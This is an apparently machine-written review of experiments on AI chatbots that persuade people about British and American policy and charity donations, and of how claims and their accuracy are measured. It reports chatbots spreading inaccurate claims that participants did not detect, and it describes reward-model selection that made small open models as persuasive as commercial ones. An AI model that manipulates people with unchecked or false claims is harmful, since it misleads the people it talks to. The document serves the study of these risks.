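# Length, factual claims and expert citations in persuasive chatbot messages, and whether what persuades is true

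## How persuasion, length, claims and accuracy are measured

Persuasive chatbots are large language models (programs trained on text to write replies) instructed to change a reader's opinion. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they wrote long messages full of factual claims and shifted political opinions further than skilled human persuaders did. The chatbots that made the most claims tended to shift opinions most, and the total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims did.

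Most of the evidence for that result comes from two studies. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models on British political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with debaters and professional canvassers. Both teams worked largely at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They used much the same methods, so a flaw in how they count or check claims would affect both studies.

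### The experiment and its unit

Researchers recruit adults online, show each of them a policy statement and ask them to rate it. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants, on scales from 0 to 100, whether they supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. They reversed the second score and averaged the three. They then randomly assigned participants to a persuasion group or a control group. The persuasion group exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support the policy. The control group usually chatted with a model about something non-political. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again.

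The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions after the conversation, in points on that scale, which researchers call percentage points (pp). Suppose 400 people rate a proposal to tax domestic flights, 200 in each group, and both groups start at an average of 45. The first group averages 57 after the persuasive conversation, and the control group averages 47 after a chat about gardening. The persuasive effect is 57 − 47 = 10 pp. The first group rose by 12 points, but the control group's 2-point rise suggests that 2 of those points would have come without persuasion, perhaps from answering the same question twice.

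An effect of 10 pp is an average, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Everyone might have moved by ten points, or a fifth of the group might have moved by fifty while the rest did not move at all. Relative figures can also be misread. If a second chatbot in the invented experiment had an effect of 8 pp, a journalist could truthfully call the first one 25% more persuasive, although the two effects differ by only two points on a hundred-point scale.

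Groups never start with exactly the same average rating, so researchers fit a regression that holds the first rating constant. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for the issue, the number of conversations the participant had already had, and differences between individual persuaders and participants, since many people took part more than once. The measured effect also depends on the control condition. If the control is a chat about gardening, the effect is that of a persuasive conversation compared with none. The effect will usually be smaller if the control is a human persuader or a fixed text, because it is then only the difference between two ways of arguing.

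### Counting and checking the claims

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that somebody could test against evidence, whether or not it is true. For instance, "Nine countries already tax domestic flights" (an invented example) is fact-checkable, but "Fairness matters" is not.

The 2025 study produced more than 600,000 chatbot messages, too many to check by hand, so Hackenburg and colleagues used two models. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the claims from each message. It was instructed to rewrite each claim so that it made sense alone, with its country, date and any named source, and to skip very obvious claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search then looked up each claim and scored it from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short explanation. A claim scoring above 50 counted as accurate. The 2026 study used a similar two-stage procedure.

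To check the model's reliability, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages and score their accuracy. The model's claim counts correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.87. Its accuracy scores correlated with their average at 0.84, while the two fact-checkers' accuracy scores correlated with each other at only 0.67.

The test has limits. A correlation shows that two raters put messages in a similar order, so a model that scored every message ten points too high would do just as well. Comparisons between chatbots are therefore safer than a claim that one chatbot was, say, 80% accurate. All 198 messages also came from a single model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose them to spread evenly from few claims to many and from low accuracy to high, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would.

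The procedure itself has other weaknesses, which would remain even if its scores matched those of humans who also judge claims one at a time. Suppose the chatbot in the invented experiment writes that a flight tax abroad cut passenger numbers by 8%, which is true, but leaves out that the numbers recovered within a year. The claim would still score close to 100. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and a checker that scores claims one at a time will mostly miss it. Rewriting each claim to stand alone also removes anything it implied when read with the claims around it.

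Scores for disputed claims are also hard to interpret. Where economists disagree about an estimate, a score of 55 may mean that the claim is half wrong or that nobody knows, and the cut-off at 50 puts it in the same category as claims that scored 95. Sources are not scored separately, so if a chatbot attributes a correct figure to a study that never reported it, a single score covers both the figure and the attribution.

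Some tools measure rhetoric without checking whether claims are true. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) score English texts on 15 rhetorical features. Their measure of "evidence" detects statistics, named sources and named entities. They warn that a high score shows that claims appear supported but does not establish that they are true or that the sources are reliable.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

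Length is measured in words per message or per conversation. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation is called information density in the 2025 study and claim density in the 2026 study. Both names are slightly misleading, because this number doesn't adjust for length. A separate measure, claims per 100 words, does. The accuracy rate is the share of checked claims that score above the cut-off.

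The number of claims and their density can move in opposite directions. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some chatbots to roughly human message length, which cut the average reply from 294 words to 55 and the claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Both versions wrote between six and seven replies per conversation, so the unrestricted chatbots wrote very roughly 1,900 words, with about 2 claims per 100 words, and the restricted ones wrote about 350, with about 3.4 claims per 100 words. The restricted chatbots persuaded less. This suggests that higher density does not make up for fewer claims, but the restricted chatbots also replied more slowly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

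Comparing claim counts across studies requires the same caution. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them, reports 12,681 claims in 1,500 conversations. That is 2.01 per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 study, although it used the same persuasion prompt and a selection of the same issues. The researchers think a newer model is the most likely reason but did not test this. Their median conversation contained 7 claims, well below the 37 just mentioned. A claim count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the prompt and the number of replies.

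The accuracy rate does not show how many false statements a person reads. At 80% accuracy, a conversation with forty claims contains eight false ones, while one with five claims contains only one. The 2025 study also averaged accuracy over conversations, so a conversation with a single claim counted as much as one with forty, and conversations without any claims were excluded.

Researchers can randomly assign a prompt or a word limit, but they cannot assign a number of claims so cleanly, because a model told to supply more facts will usually also change its length, tone and use of sources. For example, the information prompt in the 2025 study, which told the model to persuade with facts and evidence, also told it to "cite specific studies and expert opinions". Saying that claims "predict" persuasion therefore means that conditions with more claims also had larger effects, and other features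 that changed along with the claims could explain part of the difference.

### Arguments, length and sources before chatbots

Psychologists tried to separate the effects of these features decades ago, using short printed messages. Much of their work starts from the theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986). Elaboration means how carefully someone thinks about the arguments in a message. People with the motivation and ability to think carefully take the central route and judge the arguments on their merits, while others take the peripheral route and rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise or attractiveness, or the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo treat the two routes as ends of a continuum, and they hold that opinions changed by careful thought last longer and predict behaviour better.

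They had tested the number of arguments as a cue in 1984. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the experiment, participants read arguments for introducing a graduation exam either the next year or in ten years, and the researchers varied the number and quality of the arguments. Participants who read that the exam was ten years away, and so had little at stake, agreed more after nine arguments than after three. For those who read that it would start the next year, the effect of the number of arguments depended on their quality.

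*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if people who were told to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts. Under this definition, a false claim counts as a strong argument if readers respond favourably after thinking about it, so the theory doesn't guarantee that careful readers will side with the accurate persuader.

A larger number of arguments can also persuade people who are paying attention. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people either six arguments or two. Those who expected to discuss the topic later, and so had a reason to think about it, changed their opinions more after six. A later experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found no significant main effect of number.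 The effect is worth taking seriously, but not every experiment has found it.

In all of these experiments, more arguments also meant more text. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to isolating length. They had 120 psychology students list what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done to protect it. A week or two later, the students read three arguments against protecting it. The long versions averaged about 160 words per argument and the short ones 71 to 83, but both contained essentially the same information.

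Among students who had listed little, the long versions moved opinions further towards the message than the short ones did, by 1.3 points on a 15-point scale when the arguments were strong and about 1.7 points when they were weak. Among students who had listed a lot, length made a difference of less than 0.2 points. Wood and colleagues suggest that people without much knowledge treat length as a sign of strength. The evidence is weak, because each cell had only about ten students and the difference in length's effect between the two groups was not statistically significant. Still, the experiment shows that extra words can persuade some readers even when the arguments stay the same.

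More research exists on the effect of naming sources. *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (O'Keefe, 1998) pooled studies that compared a message naming its sources with one that gave the same information without them. Across 23 comparisons and 5,358 people, the average correlation between naming sources and persuasion was 0.064. In the 13 comparisons where nothing else differed, it was 0.073 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.128), which corresponds to about 0.15 standard deviations. If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points (an assumed figure), naming sources would add between three and four points of persuasion, a fair fraction of the effect of a whole chatbot conversation.

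Readers would probably respect almost all the sources cited in those studies. O'Keefe found only a few experiments on poor sources, and their results conflict. In one, citing weak sources seemed to make the message less persuasive, while in another it worked better than citing nobody. He also found no sign that changing several features along with the citations added to the effect. The average effect in those mixed comparisons was 0.050, and the interval included zero.

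### Three ways in which more claims could persuade

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the number of claims predicts persuasion, and they say they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the case. More claims may instead raise the chance that a reader meets the one that matters to them, in which case most of the 37 could have no effect on any given person. Or readers may take the number itself as a sign of a strong case, as in the 1984 experiment, without weighing the individual claims.

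Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If a claim persuades because it fits the reader, a chatbot that knew its reader well enough could persuade with only two or three claims. If readers respond to the number of claims alone, irrelevant claims should persuade nearly as well as relevant ones, and on Petty and Cacioppo's theory the change in attitude should fade fast.

The hints so far are mixed. The chatbots' advantage over humans was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue. This fits the idea that readers treat the number of claims as a cue, but people who know less also have more to learn from each claim. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the chatbots had kept at least as large a share of their effect as the human persuaders had, which would be surprising if readers had merely been counting claims. On any of the three accounts, a false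 claim works as well as a true one unless the reader notices it is false.

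## Chatbots against champion debaters and professional canvassers

For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for people who could out-argue a chatbot, and gave them money and time to prepare. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in which a person or a chatbot tried to persuade one of 6,923 participants. The human persuaders were paid workers from an online panel, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers, who raise money for charities by talking to strangers. On average, the chatbots were more persuasive than every group. They lost this advantage only when the researchers made them write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters.

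### The human persuaders

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In three of the four experiments, they discussed one of ten statements about British policy, for instance that the UK should return objects such as the Parthenon Marbles, keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. Each statement included a drawback. The drawback of raising the pension age was that more people in demanding jobs would work into their late sixties.

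After a participant rated a statement, the software paired them at random with a chatbot or with a human persuader who was online. They took turns typing messages for up to ten rounds, and the participant could stop after the second. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. A typical conversation had six or seven rounds and took 14 minutes. The chatbots ran on six models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and all received the information prompt, which had worked best in the 2025 study.

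The least prepared persuaders were 132 Prolific workers, a sample meant to represent the UK population. They earned £12 an hour, plus £10 if they finished in the top tenth, and had no notice of the task.

To find more persuasive people, the researchers held a tournament. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations, and those who seemed most persuasive advanced to the next round. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part. They earned £24 an hour and had four days' notice. The best four persuaders won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Everyone also received a bonus for each conversation in proportion to their persuasive effect. Matching the chatbots' effect would have earned £15 per conversation, and the tournament winners averaged about £8.

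All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and eleven were continental champions, and they had competed for nine years on average. The researchers let them vote on which statements to use, gave them three weeks' notice and paid them £30 an hour for about eight hours of research. The debaters held about five practice conversations and competed for the same prizes and bonuses as the tournament winners.

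The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, received the statements a week ahead and competed for the same prizes, but did not get the bonus for each conversation.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | Chatbots' lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
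| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |

The two figures in each row add up to an effect of about 13 percentage points for the chatbots. This is more than 1.5 times the debaters' effect, but the difference is less than five points on a hundred-point scale.

Choosing persuaders by their results helped, since the tournament winners had about one and a half times the effect of ordinary workers. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners despite their long experience. The written format may have put them at a disadvantage, because asking people for donations gives little practice in typing an argument for a higher pension age.

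### How widely the lead held

An average can hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The most persuasive, a debater who had received extra coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, four points below the chatbots' average in the same analysis.

These individual estimates are noisy because an ordinary worker held only about eight conversations and a debater about eighteen. The statistical model reduces the noise by pulling each estimate towards the average for the person's group, which also makes the top scorers look closer to average. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Of 318 estimates (43 debaters had two, one from before coaching and one from after), only 3 were significantly above the chatbots'. If humans and chatbots had been equally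 good, chance would have produced about 16. A rare person who beats the chatbots could still exist, but the study contains no evidence of one.

The chatbots also led on all ten statements, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Their lead was larger among participants who initially agreed less with the statement. It was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 pp at the 75th. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Knowledge of the issue mattered less. The lead was 7.0 pp among people who knew less and 5.4 pp among people who knew more.

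Of the participants who initially opposed a statement, 48% of those who talked to a chatbot ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Some of these participants probably started near the middle of the scale, where a small shift could switch their side, so the result does not mean that chatbots converted half of all firm opponents.

Between 3.5% and 5% of participants left before giving a final rating, and in the first two experiments fewer people left the chatbot conversations than the human ones. These dropouts could have distorted the comparison if the people who quit were unusually easy or hard to persuade. When the researchers recalculated the lead under extreme assumptions about who was missing, a method known as Lee bounds, it stayed above zero.

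### Coaching the debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuaders could improve by studying the chatbot that had beaten them, as board game players have done with game-playing programs. They invited the debaters back, and 43 came for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the chatbot, read its instructions, and review their own earlier conversations. They could see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and what the chatbot would have written in their place at any point. Then they argued for the same statements again, under the same incentives.

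The debaters did become more like the chatbots. Their messages grew by about ten words (19%), and they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation (54%), which implies a rise from about 3 claims to about 4.6. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The chatbots still led by 4.1 pp.

The debaters gained almost nothing by making 50% more claims, but this doesn't show that claims matter little. They still made far fewer than the chatbots, which made about 37 per conversation, and they could hardly have typed fast enough to catch up. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the chatbots produced 294 words in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would take more than eight minutes, and a conversation with six or seven of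 them would take nearly an hour.

### Slowing the chatbots down

In the same experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried the reverse and held some chatbots to human limits. They delayed each reply by a random interval averaging about 92 seconds and told the models to write about 51 words, both close to the debaters' averages. The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day with a simple formula:

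new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of its conversations, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, to bring its final average down to 51. The restricted chatbots ended up averaging 55 words per reply.

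Under these limits, the chatbots' lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 pp, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Unrestricted chatbots in the same experiment beat the restricted ones by 4.2 pp. The restricted chatbots exchanged just as many messages with participants, so people leaving early does not explain the lost lead.

This is the study's best evidence about causes, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. Being able to write a lot instantly added about four points. But the restriction changed length and speed together. The delays added up to about ten minutes per conversation, during which a participant might lose interest or start reading something else.

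Two more groups, one with chatbots that sent short messages at once and one with chatbots that sent long messages after a delay, would have separated the effects of length and delay. An experiment on conspiracy beliefs, described later, gives some reason to doubt that length alone explains the result, because halving the length did not reduce persuasion.

Participants also rated their partners. They scored the restricted chatbots about 12 points lower than the unrestricted ones, both for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants learned from them. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood were only six or seven points lower, and the restricted chatbots were rated 7.5 points higher for seeming human. The researchers see this as a sign that the restriction worked mainly by reducing information. That is plausible, but people who have just changed their minds have a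 reason to call the arguments strong, so the ratings may partly be a result of persuasion.

### How much the number of claims explains

The restriction also cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. To see whether claims tracked persuasion more generally, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a line to the average number of claims and the average effect in each human and AI condition of the first two experiments. They used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 3 claims to 6 should add as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

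In a linear fit, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). The number of words predicted the effect less well.

The R² of 0.89 describes a small set of averages; it would be extraordinary for individual people. It was also 0.89 for the human persuaders alone, but there were only four human groups, and four random points would fit a line that well about once in eighteen tries. The groups also differed in skill, pay and preparation, and better persuaders may do several things better, including finding facts.

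The researchers then tested whether chatbots had any advantage beyond making more claims. When they held the number of claims constant in a regression on individual conversations, the difference between humans and chatbots was no longer statistically significant. At the same number of claims, humans were an estimated 0.9 pp less persuasive than chatbots when the restricted chatbots were excluded (confidence interval −3.0 to 1.1) and 1.4 pp more persuasive when they were included (−0.1 to 3.0). Hackenburg and colleagues say this is consistent with claims accounting for much of the chatbots' lead.

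However, the data contain little direct evidence about how persuasive a human making 37 claims would be, because even the coached debaters averaged fewer than five. The regression estimates this by assuming that the same logarithmic line holds across the whole range. The restricted chatbots partly fill the gap between humans and unrestricted chatbots, and including them moved the estimate by more than two points.

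The restricted chatbots also make it possible to separate the number of claims from their density. The table compares these chatbots with the coached debaters and the unrestricted chatbots.

| | Coached debaters | Restricted chatbots | Unrestricted chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 61 | 55 | 294 |
| Replies per conversation | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Words per conversation | about 290 | about 350 | about 1,900 |
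| Claims per conversation | about 4.6 | about 12 | about 37 |
| Claims per 100 words | about 1.6 | about 3.4 | about 1.9 |
| Persuasive effect | 9.7 pp | about 9.7 pp | about 13.8 pp |

The figures for words per conversation and claims per 100 words are approximate because they come from multiplying and dividing averages. They will be slightly off if, for instance, longer conversations tend to contain shorter replies. The differences are large enough that this should not change the order.

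The restricted chatbots made the most claims per word, yet they persuaded no better than the debaters. They made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters in a similar number of words and had the same effect, so the total number of claims doesn't perfectly predict persuasion either. In this one comparison, length predicts the result better than the number of claims does.

The chatbots made 37 claims, compared with the debaters' 3 before coaching, a difference of about 3.6 doublings. The chatbots led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 percentage points in the analysis used for the coaching experiment, which combines the data differently from the main results. That is roughly 1.7 points per doubling.

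Going from 3 claims to 4.6 is about 0.6 of a doubling, so at this rate coaching should have added about one point. The debaters did gain one point, so their disappointing result fits the claims explanation. But the restricted chatbots should have beaten the coached debaters by about 2.3 points, and the upper limit of the confidence interval for that comparison is 1.6. Starting the calculation from the 4.6-point lead in the main results lowers the expected advantage to about 1.8 points, which is still just above the interval.

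The rate per doubling is uncertain, so this is only weak evidence that either waiting for short replies did some harm of its own or the debaters had a skill that a count of claims does not measure.

### Whether people notice inaccurate claims

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion at least as well, so this result fits the idea that false claims persuade too.

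This comparison is not conclusive. The automated checker's mistakes in judging accuracy add noise to the number of accurate claims but not to the total, and that noise weakens the correlation for accurate claims. With so few conditions, part of the difference could also be due to chance.

The participants' impressions are more direct evidence. Their sense of being lied to was almost unrelated to how accurate their partner had been. The correlation was 0.05, which means accuracy accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in suspicion. Accuracy varied widely between models, so the correlation is unlikely to be low just because everyone was about equally accurate. People in a 14-minute conversation about the pension age apparently have little idea whether their partner's facts are right.

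A persuader who makes false claims therefore risks little in a conversation like this. This doesn't mean that false claims work better than true ones, or that a chatbot has to be inaccurate to be persuasive. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

The researchers add that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so the effect on the public depends on how truthful chatbots are compared with the persuasion they replace. Suppose a chatbot that makes 37 claims, 80% of them accurate, replaced a canvasser who makes 5, 60% of them accurate. A larger share of the claims voters hear would be true, but the number of false claims would rise from two to about seven.

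### Donations to charity

Hackenburg and colleagues asked for money in their fourth experiment, since changing a rating on a screen requires no sacrifice. They had reason to expect a different result because earlier research had suggested that conversations full of information, which work well for changing opinions, are less effective at getting people to take political action.

They also chose a cause that suited the canvassers. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The chatbot ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments, with instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

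Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after a conversation of about ten minutes. Compared with a control group that had discussed something unrelated, the chatbot raised the average donation per participant by 17.2p and the canvassers raised it by 6.4p. The chatbot got more people to donate, and its donors also gave more on average.

The experiment shows that the chatbots' advantage can extend to real, though very small, sums of money. It is much weaker evidence that factual claims caused that advantage. There was no restricted chatbot this time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts about the charity from the effects of the messages' length and speed.

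Participants' ratings don't settle the matter either. They rated their partner on seven possible reasons for giving, including emotion, anticipated regret and information about what a donation would achieve. The chatbot scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although its instructions included only one. It may have used several approaches at once, or people who had just decided to give may have rated everything about the conversation more generously.

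The participants were also giving away money they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the results may differ for large or regular donations, and for other important decisions such as how to vote.

### Fading and the limits of the setting

In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the chatbots had kept at least as large a share of their effect as the human persuaders had. But if both effects fade by the same proportion, the chatbots' lead in percentage points shrinks too. If both had halved, for example, the chatbots' lead over the debaters would have fallen from 4.6 pp to 2.3 pp.

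All of these conversations took place in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues say that people may do better or worse when speaking or face to face, where rapport could matter more. They cite two findings that make a large difference less likely. Political videos have persuaded only slightly better than text, and attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

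Speech could still shrink the chatbots' lead by removing most of their advantage in speed. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people commonly speak at around 150, and a chatbot that talks has to keep to a pace its listener can follow. If the chatbots won by delivering more information in the same time, their lead should be smaller in a spoken conversation, though the study did not test this.

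Attention is another limit. The participants were paid, and they spent a median of 14 minutes on a conversation about policy. Few voters would give a campaign that much time. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more than skill. They add that nobody yet knows how often chatbots will replace other persuasion and how often they will reach people who would otherwise have heard none.

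In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that chatbots probably do not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include holding people's attention, building relationships and deceiving them, and a single typed conversation about a policy tests little of that.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a better persuader than any human, the effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. This lack of evidence is hard to interpret. A campaign that persuaded people with chatbots might have good reasons to keep quiet about it, but we would also expect to find little evidence if the hard part is getting people to start the conversation and keep reading.

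## Nineteen models on 707 political issues

The information prompt that the chatbots used against the debaters came from an earlier and much larger study. Hackenburg and colleagues ran it in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025 and published it in *Science* in December 2025. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the reader, and measured how much opinions changed and how accurate the chatbots' claims were. The instructions and training that made chatbots more persuasive usually also made them produce more claims, and in several cases less accurate ones.

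### The people, the issues and the models

The study's three experiments had 76,977 participants, counting people again for each experiment they joined. Going by their Prolific accounts, there were 42,357 different people. The overlap shouldn't bias comparisons between chatbots, because the researchers randomly assigned people to them each time. But the sample was smaller, and more practised, than if 76,977 different people had each taken part once.

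Most people in the first experiment held two conversations. The whole study produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

The researchers took ten policy statements from YouGov polls for the opening conversations. They then collected more from other YouGov topics and from statements GPT-4o wrote, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Discarding the unclear and irrelevant ones left another 697. With so many issues, one unusual topic is unlikely to have produced the results.

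The smallest of the 19 models was a version of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest were probably GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the leading models of early 2025 but are now well behind the best.

Some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 pp, compared with about 9 pp for a conversation with the same model. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5 pp. The conversations let people reply, but they probably also contained more text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of length.

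Conversation's advantage over a single message may also be short-lived. When the researchers asked participants in the first experiment again a month later, the conversation's remaining effect was 3.2 points and the single message's was 3.0. Both figures are uncertain by a point or more, but the gap had clearly shrunk.

### Eight prompts

In each persuasive conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The table shows how much each one added to the persuasive effect of the basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The last two columns cover the third experiment, which tested two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

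| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Effect against basic prompt, all experiments | Effect against basic prompt, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supply facts and evidence | +2.3 pp | +2.8 pp | 21.8 |
| Mega | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.4 pp | +1.9 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.3 pp | +1.2 pp | 12.8 |
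| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 pp | −0.9 pp | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | – | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories and share experiences | 0.0 pp | −0.8 pp | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the reader's own moral values | −0.8 pp | −1.8 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the reader's views before arguing | −1.5 pp | −3.5 pp | 2.4 |

The information prompt had an average effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for the basic prompt. The difference is 2.26 points on the hundred-point scale, a relative gain of 27%.

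Hackenburg and colleagues think the information prompt was the most persuasive because facts and evidence change minds more than appeals to identity or emotion do. But any of several features of the prompt could have helped. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reproduces the full wording, which casts the model as a canvasser and tells it to lead with its most compelling evidence, explain abstract ideas with analogies, answer common misconceptions, cite studies and experts, and avoid emotional appeals.

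The prompt also includes instructions to give "NEW information" that the reader is unlikely to know and to present it clearly and authoritatively, but no instruction to make sure the information is true. A later experiment on conspiracy theories added such an instruction, a truth constraint.

Deep canvassing and moral reframing scored low when chatbots used them, but human canvassers have changed minds with both. A reader may care less about being listened to by a machine. The chatbots seem to have followed their instructions. When GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations, the strategy it detected most strongly under each prompt was the assigned one, though no human checked these grades.

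The information prompt does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt on four models in August 2025, with 12,988 people and two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. It measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, so its results are not comparable with points on the British scale.

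With GPT-4.1, the information prompt moved that share by 12.7 percentage points, while a plain instruction to persuade moved it by 17.1. The difference is probably too large to be chance. Claude, Gemini and Grok did one or two points better with the information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. After a second experiment with newer models, Chen and colleagues concluded that the information prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT substantially less so.

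This result covers only two issues, compared with 707, and some arguments may suit the minimum wage better than others. It is still a reason not to treat the 27% gain as a general property of the prompt. The gain may depend on what a model does without instructions on how to persuade.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive through training. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. They built it by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier GPT-4o conversations in which they knew how the participant's opinion had changed. The copy was trained to read a conversation up to any point and predict that change.

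In a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each of its turns. The reward model scored them all, and the software sent the participant only the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a participant objects that a tax on domestic flights would punish families who save all year for a holiday. One candidate reply expresses sympathy, another gives the share of households that never fly, and a third proposes exempting one flight a year. If the reward model predicts final opinions of 54, 58 and 56, the participant sees only the reply about households. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

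The gain from this method depends on how much the candidates differ. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Generating more candidates therefore helps only a little, and it is useless if the model produces nearly the same reply each time. The gain also depends on how accurately the reward model predicts what persuades people.

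The method raised the persuasive effect of two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, by 2.3 pp from an average of 7.3 pp. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, matching GPT-4o in the same experiment. Somebody with modest equipment could therefore build a model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of the time.

Commercial models gained only 0.6 pp on average, even though the researchers raised the number of candidate replies to 20 in the third experiment. The researchers suggest these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The reward model also compared only replies written under the same prompt, so it could not switch from storytelling to evidence halfway through a conversation. A system without that restriction might do better.

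Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, was less useful. The researchers trained the two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised the persuasive effect by 0.3 pp, which could easily be due to chance.

### What the number of claims explains

To test whether claims could account for these differences, the researchers calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion under each prompt, separately for each round of conversations, and then combined the results. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

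The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The interval is probably this wide mainly because the analysis compares only eight prompts, even though thousands of people saw each one.

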